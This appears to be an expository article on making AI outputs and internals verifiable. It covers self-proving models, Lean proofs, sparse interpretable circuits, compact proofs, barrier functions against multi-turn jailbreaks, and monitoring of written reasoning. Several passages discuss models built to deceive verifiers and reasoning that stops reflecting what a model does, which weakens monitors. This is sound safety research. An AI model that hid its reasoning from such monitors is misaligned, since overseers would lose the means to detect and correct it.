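Under ARIA's revised plan, frontier models would produce firewalls and controllers that come with proofs, but the models themselves would remain unverified. Other researchers have tried to make more of a model's work checkable: its individual answers, the computation inside the network, whole conversations, and the reasoning it writes before answering. The checks get weaker in roughly that order. A short program can check whether an answer is correct, but nobody can prove that written reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer. Most of the experiments use models far smaller than commercial ones.

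### Answers that come with a proof

A high benchmark score doesn't tell a user whether the answer on the screen is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, therefore train a model to back up each answer with a proof. They call this a self-proving model. Unlike α,β-CROWN, their verifier ignores the network's weights and checks one answer at a time. The protocol is an interactive proof, an idea that Goldwasser and two co-authors introduced in 1985:

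1. The model receives an input x and gives an answer y.
2. The verifier asks a question and the model replies, for a fixed number of rounds. In the simplest protocols the verifier asks nothing, and the model just sends a proof.
3. The verifier accepts or rejects y.

A person writes a verifier for one kind of problem and proves that it is complete and sound. Completeness means that, for every input, a good enough model could get the verifier to accept the correct answer. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever the model replies.

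When a full proof would be too long to check, a verifier can test a program's claim by asking it questions. Suppose a program claims that two diagrams of dots and lines differ in structure, not just in how they are drawn. The verifier secretly picks one at random, shuffles its dots and asks the program which diagram it came from. A powerful enough program can always tell if the structures differ, but it has to guess if they are the same, because the shuffled drawing contains no clue. A false claim has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of surviving 20 rounds.

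Soundness means that the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. This holds for every input and every model, even one built to deceive and given unlimited computing power. The model's ability to produce proofs is guaranteed only on average over inputs. Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability as the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the verifier accepts its answer. A model with verifiability β answers at least a fraction β − s of those inputs correctly.

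They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 84 and 30 it is 6. The proof is a pair of whole numbers a and b such that

84a + 30b = 6,

for example a = −1 and b = 3. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Nothing more is necessary, because any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides 84a + 30b. It therefore divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. A model that answers 3 will never find a valid pair, since 84a + 30b is always a multiple of 6, and the answer 12 fails because 12 doesn't divide 30. In this protocol s is exactly zero.

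The team trained transformers with 6.3 million weights on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of accepted proofs with working | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs, and the training program adjusts the weights only when the verifier accepts one. This method needs no example proofs, but the model must already succeed some of the time. It was also slow, taking four million training steps where the other methods took 100,000. (The paper variously gives the starting point for this stage as 40%, 48% and 60.3%, so the size of the gain is uncertain.)

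For the last row, each example also included the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the divisor. However many steps the examples showed, the model proved more answers than that many steps could have reached, so it had learned more than the steps it was shown.

Learning to write proofs lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, but a user of the best model can be certain of 96% of its answers. About two-thirds of the remaining answers are also correct but have a faulty proof, and the user can't tell which ones.

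In principle the method could apply to many problems, because interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Producing them may take an impractical amount of computation, though. Each kind of problem also needs its own verifier, and so far its own model. It also needs an exact definition of a correct answer, which a request for career advice doesn't have.

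### Verifiers in training and verifiers in use

Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now widely used to train language models, as an implementation of their feedback method. But a developer can train a model with a checking program and then release the model without it, so a user who asks a new question gets no proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly distinguishes most machine learning work on provers and verifiers, which uses the pair for training, from self-proving models, where a fixed verifier checks each answer.

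Where nobody can write a verifier by hand, researchers have trained one, as in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), but this weakens the guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that a language model acting as verifier may reject good arguments or accept flawed ones on subjects near the limit of its competence. The paper therefore claims no formal soundness, and its experiments measure how well the verifier's verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.

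*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes conditions under which a learned verifier can reject every false chain of reasoning for most problems, including chains unlike any in its training data. The problems must come from the same distribution as the training problems, and every step must come from a finite list of legal steps. Neither condition suits a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

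### Mathematics and code

In mathematics, one verifier can check proofs for different kinds of problems. People and AI systems can write theorems and their proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small trusted program checks every step. Amit and colleagues count models that write Lean proofs as self-proving models for a particular proof system.

Developers use the checker to train such models as well as to check their work. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) describes two models, with 8 and 32 billion weights. The models try to prove a large set of statements, the checker picks out the correct proofs, and the team trains the models on those before repeating the process. The team then uses reinforcement learning, on about 46,000 problems for the smaller model and 67,000 for the larger. The model must write a complete proof for half of these problems and repair a failed attempt for the other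 half. The team therefore uses failed proofs in training much as developers of neural controllers use counterexamples.

Someone checking a result in Lean can skip the proof but has to read the theorem carefully, because it may not mean what it appears to mean. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. The statement "(a − b) + b = a" is true for all a and b in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean it fails for a = 3 and b = 5, where the left side is 5. Someone who translates a theorem into Lean without noticing such conventions may prove a different theorem from the one they intended.

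Verified code has the same weakness. It consists of a specification, a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Suppose a function should return the larger of two natural numbers, a and b, but its specification requires only that the result be at least as large as each. A program that returns a + b can be validly proved to meet that specification. To rule out this program, the specification must also require that the result be either a or b.

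Even with a good specification, a developer can't yet rely on a model to produce both the program and its proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a May 2026 thesis, tries two remedies. One trains the model on the verifier's feedback. The other runs the model inside a program that decides when to split a task, repair a failed proof or stop. The thesis concludes that these techniques narrow the gap between written specifications and verified code but don't close it, and that larger models or more attempts alone won't be enough. Even in the Signal project, people reviewed the agents' work.

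As with ARIA's firewalls, a proof of an answer covers only the answer, not the model that produced it, so the model may still fail on the next question. The model may also have several valid answers to choose from. The pair (4, −11) proves that 6 is the greatest common divisor just as well as (−1, 3) does, as do infinitely many other pairs. The choice hardly matters for divisors, but two programs that meet the same specification may differ in speed, or in how much their running time reveals about a password. The user therefore has to write every difference that matters into the specification.

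### Circuits that people can read

To learn about the model itself, researchers have to look inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network uses. This is hard in an ordinary network because each neuron connects to many others and takes part in unrelated tasks.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, designed networks at OpenAI to be easier to read. After each training step, their program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps nearly all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

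The models learned to predict Python code. To test them, the team wrote 20 tasks that each required choosing between two continuations, such as ending a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they then removed parts of the model until they had the smallest circuit that still did the task well. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall prediction error.

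The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another responds differently to single and double marks. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The model still did the task when the team froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, but performance collapsed when they removed the circuit and left the rest alone.

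Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The team therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. A successful prediction like this is much better evidence for an explanation than plausibility is.

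Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense matrices. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits easier to read but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both readability and predictions. However, the team had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the same two obstacles, computation and scale.

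Gao and colleagues think training a frontier model this way is infeasible. They hope instead to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and to study which patterns recur in larger models. They also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned translations between the two at each layer. When they altered the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other kind of quotation mark. A sparse model trained on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, might help explain part of a frontier model in the same way.

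Later work supports the claim that the remaining nonzero weights are easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in Pythia-70m, a small dense model used for comparison.

A readable circuit is not a proof, since the tests cover prompts from one task. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect way to show that a circuit is faithful to the model. In their more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also have other functions. Sparse transformers may be easier to verify than dense ones, as Xiao and colleagues found for sparse image classifiers, but Gao and colleagues measured the size of circuits, not how quickly a verifier could prove something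 about them.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an understanding of how a very small network works to obtain proofs about it. The network is a transformer with a single attention head and about 8,300 weights. It reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest.

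There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can try them all. The 151 models the team trained were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. Trying every input proves that figure without requiring any understanding of the model, but the number of inputs grows quickly with the length of the list. A list of ten numbers would have more than 10¹⁸ possibilities.

The team found that all the models use the same method. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, then copies what it attends to. In the list 20, 23, 21, 5, the 23 gets about 90% of the attention. A list with one 23 and three 22s is much harder, because the 23 gets only about 53%.

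A proof can use this explanation to skip most of the inputs. One version checks only lists with at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other. Attention averages over the list, so the results for these simple lists bound the results for lists with a mixture of other numbers. Shorter proofs rely on the explanation even more.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
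|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Use the explanation to avoid most of those checks | 70.2% | About 2 million |
| The same, without one refinement of the bounds | 34.9% | About 2 million |

The models are the same in every row, so the guarantee falls only because of what the proofs fail to capture. The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes 16 times less arithmetic than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower.

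The loss comes from small irregularities in the weights that the explanation doesn't cover. A proof has to cover the case where they don't cancel out. Suppose 100 unexplained parts each push the output up or down by 0.1. If the directions are random, the total is typically about 1, but the proof has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of errors as a key challenge for the approach. The problem would probably be worse in a deep network, where errors from one layer pass through all the later ones.

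These proofs bound accuracy over all inputs, so they cover more than a robustness proof for a single image does. The team trained the models in the usual way and explained them afterwards. Certified training has succeeded in control, which suggests that penalizing the unexplained errors during training might make the short proofs tighter.

Other groups have extended the method to slightly harder tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies it to networks that combine rearrangements of four or five objects. Its explanation of these networks improves on earlier ones and so allows shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. It covers the layers that process each token separately, which the model of Gross and colleagues didn't have. Checking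 such a layer by brute force takes time proportional to the number of weights times the number of inputs. The paper aims for time proportional to the number of weights alone, by showing that the layer approximately computes an integral.

All of these are still toy problems. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (June 2026) identifies the reliance on human-written proofs as the main bottleneck for larger models. AI systems that write formal proofs might remove that bottleneck, but they wouldn't remove the unexplained errors, because those are a property of the network.

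### Barrier functions for conversations

Control engineers have a certificate for avoiding danger as well as for reaching a goal. A barrier function h assigns a number to each state and is negative at every unsafe one. One common condition requires, for every state x where h(x) is at least zero and the state x′ one step later, that

h(x′) ≥ (1 − α)h(x),

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. Take a robot that approaches a wall, with h as the distance to the wall and α = 0.2. From 10 metres away it may move to 8 metres, then to 6.4, and so on. It can cover at most a fifth of the remaining distance at each step, so it never hits the wall. As with a Lyapunov function, checking one step from every state covers the whole future, but a barrier function needs no goal, which makes it a more natural fit for a chatbot.

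*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* applies the idea to conversations that drift towards a harmful response over several messages. The state is a list of numbers that summarizes the conversation so far. The system learns from recorded conversations how each message changes this state, and also learns a neural barrier function over the states. It filters out a message if the barrier function predicts that it would take the conversation into the unsafe region. The abstract calls this "ensuring invariant safety", meaning that a conversation that starts in the safe region stays there.

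That conclusion follows from the mathematics only within the learned model of the dialogue. It carries over to real conversations under three further assumptions:

- The barrier condition holds at every state the conversation can reach, and not only at the states in the training data.
- The learned model correctly predicts how each message changes the state, or someone has bounded its error.
- A summary that counts as safe never stands for a harmful conversation.

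*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) works out the third requirement for physical systems. A summary may count as safe only if no unsafe state has the same summary. Suppose the summary records a robot's distance from a wall but not its speed. At one metre, a slow robot can stop in time and a fast one can't, so the designer has to treat one metre as unsafe for both. An engineer can make this calculation if they can describe the unsafe states. For a chatbot, the designer would have to know which summaries any harmful conversation could produce. That would require a complete definition of harm, which nobody has.

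The second assumption is doubtful too. *TRACE* (2026), which compares several defences, notes that the dialogue barrier was trained on conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, but applies it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The barrier may still be a useful filter there, and tests can measure how useful, but training on one model's replies gives no guarantee for another's.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) adjusts the numbers inside a language model as it writes, without changing the model's weights. Small neural networks learn to tell safe internal states from unsafe ones, and the system uses them as barrier functions to steer the model back towards safe states. In one test, 0.86% of responses were harmful with five-layer barrier networks, compared with 2.89% with simple linear classifiers. The paper claims no worst-case guarantee, because the barriers are learned from finite data and a safe internal state doesn't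 ensure safe text.

So the proof shows that the conversation stays safe if the learned models are right, and the evidence that they are right comes from tests. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) largely agrees, noting that roboticists have ways to work out when a cautious approximation of the safe states preserves safety, but that researchers haven't yet applied them systematically to foundation models. Even for physical systems, a valid barrier is often hard to find, as *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) observes.

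A designer can avoid most of these problems by choosing a state that software can track exactly, such as an agent's running total of spending. The guarantee then covers only overspending.

### Keeping written reasoning informative

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A person or another model can monitor this text for signs that the model is about to do something it shouldn't. The text is useful only if it reflects what the model is doing, and developers can affect that through training. If graders reward reasoning that looks good, training will favour it whether or not it is informative. Developers can avoid this direct pressure by hiding the reasoning from the graders and scoring only the answers and actions.

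This resembles design for verifiability, because the developer chooses the training objective to make a later check more reliable. But monitoring has no counterpart to soundness, the guarantee that a verifier for greatest common divisors rejects every wrong answer, even from a model built to deceive it. A monitor depends on what the model happens to write, so developers can only test how well it works, by giving a model tasks where they already know what it did and counting how often the monitor detects this from the reasoning.

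Even when graders see only a model's answers, training still indirectly changes how it reasons, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answers. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that its graders do not see the reasoning and that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Without a comparable model whose graders did see the reasoning, we cannot tell whether hiding it made the fall smaller.
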